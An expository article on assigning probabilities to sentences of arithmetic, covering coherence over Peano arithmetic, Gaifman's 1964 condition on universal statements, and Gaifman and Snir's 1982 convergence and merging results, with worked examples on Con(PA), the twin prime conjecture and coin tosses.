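# Assigning probabilities to arithmetical sentences: from Gaifman to logical inductors

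## Probability, proof and truth in arithmetic

Assigning probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic is a problem in both mathematical logic and the philosophy of probability. Each such sentence is true or false of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., and no chance process decides which, but people still hold degrees of belief about sentences they can neither prove nor refute. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. The digit is fixed, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so a sensible person gives each of the ten candidates a probability of about one in ten. The formal study of such probabilities asks which assignments are reasonable and which of them a machine could compute. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, trace this study back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964.

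Three sentences with different relations to proof make good test cases. A calculation refutes the first, "2^67 − 1 is prime", which Marin Mersenne believed in the seventeenth century. The second, Con(PA), is the arithmetical statement that the usual axioms for the whole numbers never lead to a contradiction. If it is true, it cannot be proved from those axioms. The third, the twin prime conjecture, states that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, and it has been neither proved nor refuted.

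### Language, axioms and models

The formal language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, successor (the operation of adding one), addition, multiplication and "less than". It also has the logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", whose variables range over numbers. Each number n has a name, its numeral, which is the symbol for zero preceded by n successor symbols. There is no symbol for powers, but 2^67 can be written as a product of 67 twos.

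Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual set of axioms in this language. A few specify how successor, addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction, one for each formula φ(x): if φ(0) holds, and φ(x + 1) holds whenever φ(x) does, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them, and therefore whether a given list of formulas is a proof. We assume from here on that PA is consistent.

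A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The standard model is the ordinary natural numbers, and an arithmetical sentence is called true if it holds in that model. Non-standard models satisfy every axiom of PA too, but they also contain elements larger than every ordinary number, which no numeral names. Adding axioms in the same language does not rule out non-standard models.

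### Ranking sentences by their quantifiers

Some sentences are harder to settle than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy measures one kind of difficulty by counting quantifiers. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over numbers below a stated limit, as in "for all y less than 100". A finite search settles any sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* build up from there:

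- A Σ1 sentence puts an unbounded "there is" in front of a formula with only bounded quantifiers.
- A Π1 sentence puts an unbounded "for all" in front of such a formula.
- A Π2 sentence begins "for all ... there is ...", and a Σ2 sentence begins "there is ... for all ...".

Higher levels add more alternations. Logicians give a set of numbers the same label as the simplest formula that defines it. A set is Δ2 if it has both a Σ2 definition and a Π2 definition.

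The sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" is at the lowest level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because it means that no two numbers below 2^67 − 1 have 2^67 − 1 as their product, and both quantifiers in that claim are bounded. One multiplication shows that it is false: 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2^67 − 1. PA can reproduce the multiplication step by step with numerals, so PA refutes the sentence.

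Writing Con(PA) as a sentence of arithmetic requires coding formulas and proofs as numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula, and every finite list of formulas, its own code number. The relation "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is then computable, and a formula of arithmetic expresses it. Con(PA) is the sentence "for all x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". It is Π1 because it has one unbounded "for all" at the front, and the rest can be checked for any given x in finitely many steps.

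The twin prime conjecture is Π2 because it can be written as "for every n there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime". The encyclopedia article *Computability Theory* describes it in terms of a search that, given n, tries n + 1, n + 2 and so on until it finds a twin pair. The conjecture is true exactly when this search ends for every n.

PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, because such a sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify by calculation. This guarantee does not extend to Π2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture. If there were a last pair of twin primes, someone who guessed it correctly could not confirm it by calculation, because the search for a later pair would never end.

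### What PA proves and what is true

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that any consistent theory which contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine can check, leaves some sentence of its own language neither proved nor refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the argument in a few steps. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if A holds of D's code number". Applying the lemma to the formula "x is not the code of a provable sentence" gives a sentence G. If PA proved G, then some number would code the proof and PA could verify that fact. By the equivalence, PA would then also prove not-G and so be inconsistent. PA therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true.

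The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out that reasoning inside PA. PA proves "if Con(PA), then G", so if it also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it does not. PA does not refute Con(PA) either, because the ordinary numbers satisfy its axioms and so everything it proves is true. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA gives a consistent theory, so it has models. In any such model, some element satisfies the formula "x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1". PA refutes that formula for each numeral, so this element can't be an ordinary number and must be one of the extra elements of a non-standard model.

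Some sentences that PA cannot prove can be proved by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. Some ordinary mathematics is also true but unprovable in PA, such as Goodstein's theorem that certain rapidly growing sequences of numbers always eventually reach zero.

The set of sentences that PA proves cannot be the same as the set of true sentences, because only the first is definable in arithmetic. It has the Σ1 definition "there is a code of a proof of x". By Alfred Tarski's theorem, the set of true sentences has no definition at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Suppose a formula Tr(x) held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that is true if and only if Tr does not hold of L's code. This contradicts the assumption about Tr, as in the liar paradox,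 so there is no such formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel discovered the undefinability of truth before the incompleteness theorems.

The true sentences of arithmetic form a theory in the loose sense. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that this theory is complete, because every sentence is either true or false in the standard model. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to it, but only because no algorithm can decide which sentences are its axioms.

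### Coherent probabilities

Let P assign to every sentence of arithmetic a number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call P coherent over a theory if it meets two conditions, stated here for PA:

1. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The familiar rules follow. A sentence and its negation exclude each other and PA proves their disjunction, so P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1. If PA proves φ and ψ equivalent, then φ and not-ψ also exclude each other and PA proves their disjunction, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) = 1. Since P(ψ) + P(not-ψ) = 1 as well, P(φ) = P(ψ).

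Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent P always comes from a probability measure over completed theories. To see why, list all sentences as φ0, φ1, φ2, ... and decide them in order. The first decision creates two branches, φ0 and not-φ0, the second creates four, and so on. Weight each branch by the probability that P gives to the conjunction of its decisions. By condition 2, the weights of a branch's two continuations add up to the weight of the branch. A branch that contradicts PA gets weight 0. An infinite path that never contradicts PA settles every sentence and is called a complete consistent extension of PA, or a completion. A standard result of measure theory extends the branch weights to a single probability measure over all completions, and P(φ) is the measure of those that contain φ. Conversely, any probability measure over completions gives a coherent P.

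For example, a mixture could give weight 0.7 to a completion of PA that contains Con(PA) and weight 0.3 to one that contains its negation. This mixture is coherent over PA and assigns Con(PA) probability 0.7.

Every completion of PA has a model, so one can also think of drawing a model of PA at random. Yuan describes coherent uncertainty in these terms, as doubt about which model is the real natural numbers. This description is at least intelligible for Con(PA), but it is an odd account of someone's uncertainty about a digit of π.

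### Logical omniscience, and a stronger demand

PA refutes "2^67 − 1 is prime". Every completion of PA therefore contains the sentence's negation, and every P that is coherent over PA gives the sentence probability 0, however hard the factors were to find. Likewise, every such P gives probability 1 to any sentence that PA proves and 0 to any sentence that PA refutes, however long the shortest proof. This includes every claim about the output of a computation that halts, because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the step-by-step record of the computation amounts to a proof. For example, P must give probability 1 to the correct value of the 10^100th digit of π and 0 to the other nine.

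The probability axioms require certainty about every logical consequence of what one accepts, which no person or computer has. This is the problem of logical omniscience. By the prime number theorem, a number near N is prime with a frequency of about 1 in ln N, and Yuan calls that a reasonable guess for a large number that nobody has tried dividing. For 2^67 − 1, it gives roughly 1 in 46, or 1 in 23 for someone who notices that the number is odd. Both estimates violate the axioms' requirement of certainty.

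The usual defence of coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that anyone who violates it will accept bets that are certain to lose money. For example, a person who pays two cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 2^67 − 1 is prime is certain to lose the two cents, because the number is composite. But only a bookmaker who already had the factors, or some other proof, could deliberately exploit this mistake, and the argument doesn't explain why a person without such a proof is unreasonable.

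Some completions of PA contain Con(PA) and others contain its negation, so a coherent P may give Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1. Someone who starts with an intermediate value and comes to accept that PA is consistent can update by ordinary conditioning, discarding the completions that contain the negation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. No one yet knows which probabilities are coherent for the twin prime conjecture, because no one knows whether PA decides it. If PA proves the conjecture, its probability must be 1; if PA refutes it, the probability must be 0; and if PA does neither, any value is allowed.

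A stronger requirement than coherence is that every true sentence of arithmetic have probability 1. Exactly one P meets it, and this P gives every false sentence probability 0. It is coherent over PA and puts all its weight on the completion that consists of the true sentences. Con(PA) then gets probability 1, given that PA is consistent. The two requirements are easy to confuse because they agree on every sentence that PA decides, but only coherence is about logical consequence.

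| Sentence | Form | Status in PA | Values open to a P coherent over PA | Value if P is certain of every truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2^67 − 1 is prime" | bounded quantifiers only | refuted | 0 | 0 |
| Con(PA) | Π1 | neither proved nor refuted | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Twin prime conjecture | Π2 | unknown | only 1 if PA proves it, only 0 if PA refutes it, otherwise anything | 1 or 0, unknown which |

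Coherence alone also doesn't fully determine the probability of a universal sentence from the probabilities of its instances. P must give probability 1 to "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" for each n, but it can still give Con(PA) the value 0.7. A further condition in Gaifman's 1964 paper rules this out. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) describes the condition as connecting the probability of a quantified sentence to limits of probabilities of finite conjunctions.

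### Guesses that settle in the limit

No algorithm computes a P that is coherent over PA. Suppose one could compute P to any desired accuracy. We could then build a theory by starting with PA and going through the list of sentences, adding either φ or not-φ for each sentence φ so that the conjunction of the added sentences always has positive probability. At least one of the two choices keeps this probability positive, and we can find such a choice by computing the probabilities of the two extended conjunctions more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0. The result would be a consistent, decidable completion of PA. But every consistent extension of PA is undecidable, which follows from the same diagonal argument as Gödel's theorem.

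A set is limit-computable if a machine can produce, for each candidate member, an endless series of yes-or-no guesses that changes only finitely often and settles on the correct answer. The set of sentences that PA proves is an example. Given a sentence, the machine starts with "no", works through all possible proofs in order, and switches to "yes" if it meets a proof of that sentence. It eventually switches for "2^67 − 1 is not prime", which PA proves. The guess for Con(PA) stays at "no" for ever, which is correct, but no stage of the search shows that this guess is final. The guess changes at most once in this example, but the definition allows any finite number of changes. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the limit-computable sets are exactly the Δ2 sets.

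A probability assignment P is limit-computable if some machine outputs, for each sentence φ, a sequence of fractions M_1(φ), M_2(φ), M_3(φ), ... as guesses that converge to P(φ). Garrabrant and colleagues construct a limit-computable P that is coherent over PA, so a machine's guesses can converge to 1 for every sentence that PA proves.

No machine can make guesses that converge to 1 on every true sentence of arithmetic and to 0 on every false one. Suppose a machine's guesses M_n(φ) did. Then φ would be true exactly when there is a stage m such that M_n(φ) exceeds 1/2 for all n after m. The language of arithmetic can express that condition, since it can describe the workings of any machine. Arithmetical truth would then be definable in the language of arithmetic, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

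## Gaifman's 1964 condition on universal statements

A coherent P can assign probability 1 to every instance of Con(PA) and a lower probability to Con(PA) itself. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, ruled this out with a condition that ties the probability of a universal statement to the probabilities of its instances. The condition makes it possible to learn universal laws from experience, but in pure arithmetic the only coherent P that satisfies it is the one that assigns probability 1 to every true sentence.

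### From Carnap's fragment to a full language

Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. His language had a countable list of names, finitely many one-place predicates such as "is black", and no quantifiers. It could express "raven 1 is black and raven 2 is black" but not "all ravens are black". Carnap also assumed that swapping names never changes a probability. Gaifman and Snir (1982) call this assumption extremely restrictive in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. They credit Gaifman's earlier work with the idea of using a full first-order language and arbitrary probabilities, and describe Łoś's proposal as a later variant of it.

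Gaifman's 1964 paper starts from a fixed set of objects, each with a name. It gives conditions under which probabilities for statements about those objects respect the logical relations between the statements (Ackerman, Freer and Patel, 2017, *Countable Infinitary Theories Admitting an Invariant Measure*). Gaifman calls an assignment that meets these conditions a measure-model. An ordinary model, in which each statement is either true or false, is the special case where every probability is 1 or 0. For arithmetic, the objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and the names are the numerals.

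Quantifiers need a rule of their own. In Gaifman and Snir's formulation, the probability of an existential statement is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances:

P(there is an n such that φ(n)) = sup P(φ(n1) or ... or φ(nk)), over all finite lists of numbers n1, ..., nk.

Adding further instances to a disjunction never lowers its probability, and every finite list is part of the list 0, 1, ..., n for some n. The supremum is therefore the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or ... or φ(n)" as n grows. Applying this to not-φ and subtracting from 1 gives the form for universal statements:

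P(for all n, φ(n)) = lim P(φ(0) and ... and φ(n)), as n goes to infinity.

Coherence alone ensures that the probability of a universal statement can't be higher than the limit in this equation, because the statement implies each finite conjunction of its instances. The Gaifman condition adds that the probability can't be lower. Hutter and colleagues prove the different forms of the condition equivalent in a more general logic. They also point out that using one name per number is enough, even though "8", "3 + 5" and "2 × 4" all denote the same number.

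### Quantifier-free values fix the rest

Once the quantifier-free sentences have probabilities, the Gaifman condition determines the probability of every other sentence. This follows directly for a sentence with one quantifier, because its probability is a limit of probabilities of quantifier-free sentences.

Two quantifiers take one more step. Consider "there is an x such that for all y, θ(x, y)", where θ has no quantifiers. By the condition, its probability is the limit, as m grows, of the probability of this disjunction:

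"for all y, θ(0, y)" or ... or "for all y, θ(m, y)".

The disjunction is logically equivalent to a single universal statement, "for all y0, ..., ym: θ(0, y0) or ... or θ(m, ym)". The condition gives the probability of that statement as a limit of probabilities of quantifier-free sentences. Each further alternation of quantifiers adds another limit. Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so the argument covers the whole language.

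For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin for every ordered pair of numbers, and let R(x, y) mean that the toss for the pair (x, y) lands heads. Any conjunction of k statements about different tosses has probability 2^−k. For a fixed x, "R(x, 0) or ... or R(x, n)" has probability 1 − 2^−(n+1), so "there is a y such that R(x, y)" has probability 1. Finite conjunctions of such statements for different x also have probability 1, and therefore so does "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)".

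Conversely, if the language has predicates but no function symbols whose interpretation is open, any additive assignment of probabilities to the quantifier-free sentences extends to a P that satisfies the condition. Gaifman and Snir prove this by treating each atomic sentence as a separate variable that can be true or false. By the compactness theorem for propositional logic, if no choice of truth values makes every sentence in an infinite set of quantifier-free sentences true, the same holds for some finite subset. The assignment is therefore countably additive, and Carathéodory's extension theorem extends it to a measure over all choices of truth values. If the language does have a function symbol f whose interpretation is open, the assignment needs an extra check. If f(0) = 0, f(0) = 1, f(0) = 2 and so on all had probability 0, the condition would give "f(0) has some value" probability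 0 as well, although that sentence is a logical truth.

Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work in 1966 and gave the condition his name. They used infinitary formulas, which can join countably many formulas by "and" or "or", so that "φ(0) and φ(1) and φ(2) and ..." becomes a single sentence. In such a language the Gaifman condition for the numbers splits into two claims:

- The infinite conjunction has the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions.
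- "For all n, φ(n)" has the same probability as the infinite conjunction.

The first is a continuity principle about probability. The second expresses the assumption that every object in the domain has a name. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, and later Scott and Krauss, with a model theory that defines probabilistic consistency and consequence by analogy with the deductive versions.

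### Learning a universal statement from its instances

Suppose someone checks the instances of "for all n, φ(n)" one by one and finds each of them true. Let C_n be the conjunction of the first n instances. The universal statement implies C_n, so its conditional probability is a simple ratio:

P(for all n, φ(n) | C_n) = P(for all n, φ(n)) / P(C_n).

Under the Gaifman condition, P(C_n) converges to P(for all n, φ(n)), so the ratio tends to 1 if the universal statement starts with a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues also prove the converse, that the ratio tends to 1 only if this starting probability is positive and P(C_n) converges to it.

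For example, suppose Ann and Ben are watching an endless series of coin tosses, and both give "every toss lands heads" probability 0.2. Ann thinks the coin has two heads with probability 0.2 and is fair with probability 0.8. Ben gives the two-headed coin 0.2 and the fair coin 0.5. He gives the remaining 0.3 to a possibility in which tosses 0, 1, 2, ... all land heads but a further, unnamed toss lands tails. First-order logic allows this because no set of first-order sentences states that the named tosses are the only ones.

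| Heads seen in a row | Ann: P(C_n) | Ann: "every toss lands heads", given C_n | Ben: P(C_n) | Ben: "every toss lands heads", given C_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.889 | 0.516 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| limit | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ann satisfies the Gaifman condition and becomes practically certain after ten heads. Ben's probability never rises above 0.4, because observing named tosses gives him no evidence against the unnamed one.

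The condition doesn't guarantee the positive starting probability. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair satisfies the condition but gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0, and that probability stays at 0 however many heads come up. An interpretation is well named if every universal statement that is false in it has a named counterexample. Hutter and colleagues state that P can learn every universal statement that is true in some well-named interpretation if and only if P satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some well-named interpretation.

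### Why doubt disappears in pure arithmetic

Sentences of pure arithmetic concern only the natural numbers and their fixed operations. If P is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then it assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and probability 0 to every false one.

The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers at the front of a sentence.

1. A sentence with no quantifiers is a combination of equations and inequalities between particular numbers. PA proves it by calculation if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so coherence gives it 1 or 0 accordingly.
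2. Suppose the claim holds for sentences with k quantifiers, and let "for all x, ψ(x)" be a true sentence with k + 1. Then ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), ... are all true and all have probability 1. A finite conjunction of sentences with probability 1 also has probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, "for all x, ψ(x)" has the limit of these values, which is 1.
3. If "for all x, ψ(x)" is false, then ψ(n) is false for some n and has probability 0. The universal sentence implies ψ(n), so it has probability 0 too.
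4. "There is an x such that ψ(x)" is equivalent to the negation of "for all x, not-ψ(x)". Moving the negation inwards turns not-ψ(x) into a formula with k quantifiers at the front, so steps 2 and 3 apply to the universal sentence. Subtracting from 1 gives the result.

Only step 2 uses the Gaifman condition. The proof needs very little of PA, since true calculations and the rules of logic are enough. Gaifman and Snir reach the same values more directly. They count a sentence as valid when it is true in every world built on the ordinary numbers. A sentence of pure arithmetic has the same truth value in all those worlds, so their definition gives it probability 1 or 0.

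Coherence and the Gaifman condition together therefore amount to certainty of every arithmetical truth, and no machine's guesses can converge to such a P.

A single application of the condition gives Con(PA) probability 1. PA proves "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" for each numeral n, so every finite conjunction of these instances has probability 1, and Con(PA) must too. The twin prime conjecture must have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A number theorist who gives it 0.95 must therefore be uncertain of some theorem of PA, have probabilities that don't add up, or violate the Gaifman condition.

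Without the condition, P can give Con(PA) a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, let P(φ) be the probability that φ holds in a model chosen by a fair coin toss between the standard model and a model M of PA in which Con(PA) is false. Like any such mixture, P is coherent over PA. Because the counterexample in M, like Ben's unlucky toss, has no name in the language, P gives each instance of Con(PA) probability 1 but Con(PA) itself only 1/2.

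This P can't learn anything about Con(PA) from the instances. It is certain of every C_n in advance, so the ratio stays at one half. The ratio is also constant for any other P that is coherent over PA, because P(C_n) is always 1. The benefit that Ann got from the Gaifman condition is therefore missing here. Mathematicians commonly treat the long failure to find a contradiction in PA as some evidence that there isn't one, but a coherent P cannot represent that reasoning as learning from the instances. Adding the Gaifman condition doesn't help, because it makes P certain of Con(PA) from the start.

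### Is the condition a norm of rationality?

The usual argument for the condition assumes that every object has a name. "Everything is φ" then can't be false without a named counterexample, and a language with only finite sentences can approximate it by longer and longer conjunctions. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives this motivation and makes the stronger claim that if the names exhaust the domain, the ordinary rules for finite combinations of sentences already entail the Gaifman condition.

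A lottery with one ticket for each natural number and exactly one winner seems to be a counterexample to the stronger claim. The language has a name for each ticket and a predicate "wins". For each k there is a world in which ticket k wins and every ticket has a name. A sentence contains only finitely many names, so it has the same truth value in every world whose winner it doesn't mention. Let P(φ) be 1 if φ is true in those worlds and 0 if it is false. This P gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in all worlds with a fully named domain, and it is additive over incompatible sentences. But it gives probability 1 to "some ticket wins" and probability 0 to "one of tickets 0 to n wins" for every n.

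Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, thought a reasonable person could hold beliefs like these. The standard mathematical theory excludes them by requiring countable additivity. This means that if infinitely many events A0, A1, A2, ... exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. In the lottery that sum is 0, although some ticket is certain to win. De Finetti required additivity only for finitely many events. Howson (2024), in *Beyond Finite Additivity*, reports two of his reasons. De Finetti claimed, on the basis of his theorem about exchangeable trials, that finite additivity supports strong enough versions of the limit theorems for repeated trials. He also objected that countable additivity rules out a fair lottery with a countably infinite number of tickets, because the tickets' probabilities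 must sum to 1 and so can't all be equal.

The betting argument for coherence doesn't clearly settle this dispute. Someone who thinks each ticket is worth nothing should be willing to give each one away. If she gives a rival all of them and promises to pay a dollar on the winner, she is certain to lose a dollar. But the rival needs infinitely many bets, and de Finetti counted only finite sets, none of which guarantees a loss here. Allowing infinite sets creates another problem, because Vann McGee, and separately Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, constructed infinite sets of bets that appear to exploit even people whose probabilities are countably additive.

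Hutter and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real experience is always finite and so never requires countable additivity. They reply that results about the limit are usually easier to prove, and that one can then sharpen them into results about finite amounts of evidence.

The problem with the fair lottery also arises in PA if all names are treated alike. Suppose that a0, a1, a2, ... label the elements of a model of PA, that different labels stand for different elements, and that swapping labels never changes a probability. Each label then has the same probability c of standing for zero. Only one label can stand for zero, so n times c is at most 1 for every n, and c must be 0. By the Gaifman condition, "some element is zero" would then have probability 0, but it is a theorem of PA. If different labels may stand for the same element, several labels can stand for zero at once, and Gaifman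 showed that every countable theory then has a symmetric measure-model. He left open which theories have one when different labels must stand for different elements. Ackerman and colleagues showed that, for countable languages and domains, they are the theories with a completion in which no element is definable from finitely many others.

Countable additivity and the Gaifman condition are closely related but not equivalent. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* develops a semantics for sentences that can mention their own probabilities, in which countably additive measures give rise to a version of the condition. But Hutter and colleagues use the compactness theorem alone to show that every coherent P comes from a countably additive measure over models, whether or not P satisfies the Gaifman condition.

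Even the lottery fits this description. In a model with tickets 0, 1, 2, ... and one further, unnamed ticket that wins, the sentences that hold are exactly those to which the lottery's P gives probability 1. The same P can therefore be described as a merely finitely additive belief about worlds where every ticket has a name, or as a countably additive belief that an unnamed ticket wins, and no sentence of the language distinguishes the two. A violation of the Gaifman condition counts as a failure of countable additivity only if we assume that every object has a name.

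With uncountably many objects, standard probability theory violates the condition. Suppose a process picks a real number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random, and the language has a name for each real number. "The process picks r" has probability 0 for every r, and so does any finite disjunction of such sentences. The supremum is therefore 0, but "the process picks some number" has probability 1. Gaifman and Snir note that for uncountable domains the condition no longer reduces to countable additivity and leads to probabilities that standard constructions don't produce. Anyone who accepts the uniform distribution therefore can't accept the supremum form as a general norm.

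In pure inductive logic, the branch of mathematical logic that continues Carnap's programme, the condition is part of the definition of a probability function. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská's 2015 book *Pure Inductive Logic*, a standard treatment of the field, studies an agent who inhabits a structure whose objects are exactly a1, a2, a3, ... but has no idea which structure it is. The condition expresses the agent's knowledge that there are no other objects. The contested principles are further requirements, such as that swapping names should not change the probabilities. This use of the condition gives little support to the view that it binds every rational person, because it depends on what the agent knows about the domain.

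A person thinking about arithmetic knows that the numerals name all the numbers, so the argument from named domains seems to apply to her. De Finetti's objection doesn't help her, since the P that gives Con(PA) probability one half is a countably additive mixture of two models. P violates the condition only because M contains elements without numerals. But she can't rule out M just by recalling that she means the ordinary numbers, because she would also have to know that Con(PA) is false in M and true of those numbers. To rule out every such model, she would have to know the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. As a norm for beliefs about pure arithmetic, the condition therefore requires much more than logical omniscience, and the logical inductors of 2016 violate it. Gaifman and Snir kept the condition, accepted certainty about every arithmetical truth, and studied uncertainty about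 facts that arithmetic doesn't settle.

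## Gaifman and Snir's probabilities over arithmetic with empirical facts added (1982)

Gaifman and Snir take the language of arithmetic, which they call L0, and add a few symbols for empirical facts, such as how a coin lands. The extended language can express both the evidence a person collects and the hypotheses she tests with it. They can then ask which hypotheses she can learn and how complex her initial probabilities must be to learn them.

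### Worlds that share one arithmetic

Besides the usual symbols of arithmetic, L0 may contain symbols for finitely many other fixed relations and functions. The full language L adds finitely many empirical predicates or function symbols. For example, an empirical predicate H(n) could mean that toss n of a coin lands heads. A world is an interpretation of the empirical symbols, so if H is the only one, a world is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. Every world has the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... as its domain, and each sentence of L0 has the same truth value in every world.

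L can describe much more than coins. A two-place predicate R(u, v), meaning "measurement u came out below the fraction v", describes a sequence of real numbers. Similar predicates describe the continuous path of a particle through space.

A sentence is valid if it is true in every world, and consistent if it is true in at least one. A probability on L assigns a nonnegative real number P(φ) to each sentence φ, subject to four clauses:

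1. If φ and ψ are true in exactly the same worlds, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
2. If φ is valid, then P(φ) = 1.
3. If φ and ψ are not both true in any world, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).
4. P satisfies the Gaifman condition.

The first three clauses resemble coherence over PA, except that truth in every world replaces provability. As Gaifman and Snir point out, each true sentence of L0, such as Con(PA), therefore has probability 1 and each false one has probability 0, so all the uncertainty is about the empirical symbols.

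For a coin that lands heads with chance p, the probability that k particular tosses land heads and l others land tails is p^k × (1 − p)^l. These values determine P on every sentence of L, including sentences that combine coin tosses with arithmetic. For a fair coin, "toss 0 lands heads and there are infinitely many twin primes" has probability 1/2 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. "Toss 0 lands heads if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes" has probability 1/2 in both cases, so we know its probability without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

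### How hard the probabilities are to define

No formula of L0 can define P on all sentences of L, because "P(φ) = 1" would then define truth for the sentences of L0, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Gaifman and Snir therefore measure the complexity of P by its values on elementary sentences, which combine atomic empirical sentences such as H(3) and H(7) using "and", "or" and "not". They call P definable if some formula of L0 picks out, for each elementary sentence and each k, a fraction within 1/k of the sentence's probability, and Δn if some Δn formula does this. If P is Δ1, the lowest level, a machine can compute these fractions, as it can for a fair coin. If P is Δ2, a machine can make guesses that converge to them.

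If P is Δn, then its values on Σm sentences are Δ(m+n), so each further alternation of quantifiers raises the complexity by at most one level. But for every P, however simple, and every m of at least 1, the values of P on Σm sentences can't be Δk for any k below m + 1. A sentence of L0 is true exactly when its probability exceeds 1/2, so a Δk definition of those probabilities would give a Δk definition of truth for the Σm sentences of L0, which exists only if k is at least m + 1.

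For a computable P, the two bounds match. Its values on Σ1 and Π1 sentences are Δ2 but not computable. Its values on Π2 sentences, which include the twin prime conjecture, are Δ3 but not Δ2, so no algorithm can compute approximations that converge to the right probability for every such sentence.

### Convergence and merging

Suppose a person checks whether the sentences φ0, φ1, φ2, ... are true, one after another. Call the sequence separating if any two different worlds disagree about at least one of the sentences. For example, the sentences describing individual tosses are separating when H is the only empirical symbol. Gaifman and Snir prove that if the sequence is separating, then for any hypothesis ψ in L, the conditional probability of ψ given the first n results converges to 1 in the worlds where ψ is true and to 0 in the worlds where it is false. Any exceptions form a set of worlds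 with probability 0 under P.

The hypothesis can be far more complex than the tests. For example, no finite number of tosses can prove or refute the hypothesis that every toss lands heads from some toss on.

The proof uses martingales, which are sequences of random quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. Conditional probabilities have this property. Ann, from the earlier example, gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0.2. She gives heads on the first toss probability 0.6, which would raise her 0.2 to 1/3, and tails probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0. The average is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

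Doob's theorem also identifies the limit as the probability of ψ given the complete infinite record of test results. If the tests are separating, only one world fits that record, so the limit is 1 if ψ is true in that world and 0 if it is false. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee this, since Ben's probability for the same hypothesis converged to 0.4 in a run of heads. Ben's tests weren't separating because they left out the unnamed toss, but worlds in L have no unnamed tosses.

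The other half of the theorem concerns two people with different initial probabilities, or priors. Two priors are compatible if they give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds. Gaifman and Snir show that definable priors are compatible if they give probability 0 to the same sentences of L. If two people with compatible priors see the same separating evidence, then with probability 1 the largest difference between their conditional probabilities across all sentences of L shrinks to 0.

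For example, suppose Carol and Dan agree that the coin has some fixed but unknown chance p of landing heads. Carol treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Dan favours high values, with a probability density of 2p. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2) for Carol and (h + 2)/(n + 3) for Dan. These probabilities are 0.667 and 0.692 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and 0.6996 and 0.6999 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

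If one person is certain that p is 1/2 and another is certain that it is 1/3, their predictions never merge. Each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so their priors aren't compatible, and they go on predicting 1/2 and 1/3 whatever they observe.

To prove merging, Gaifman and Snir use the fact that one of two compatible priors has a density g relative to the other, as Dan's has relative to Carol's. The evidence gives better and better estimates of g. The gap between the two conditional probabilities of ψ has an upper bound that depends on the error in the estimate of g but not on ψ. This bound goes to 0, so the gap closes uniformly over all hypotheses.

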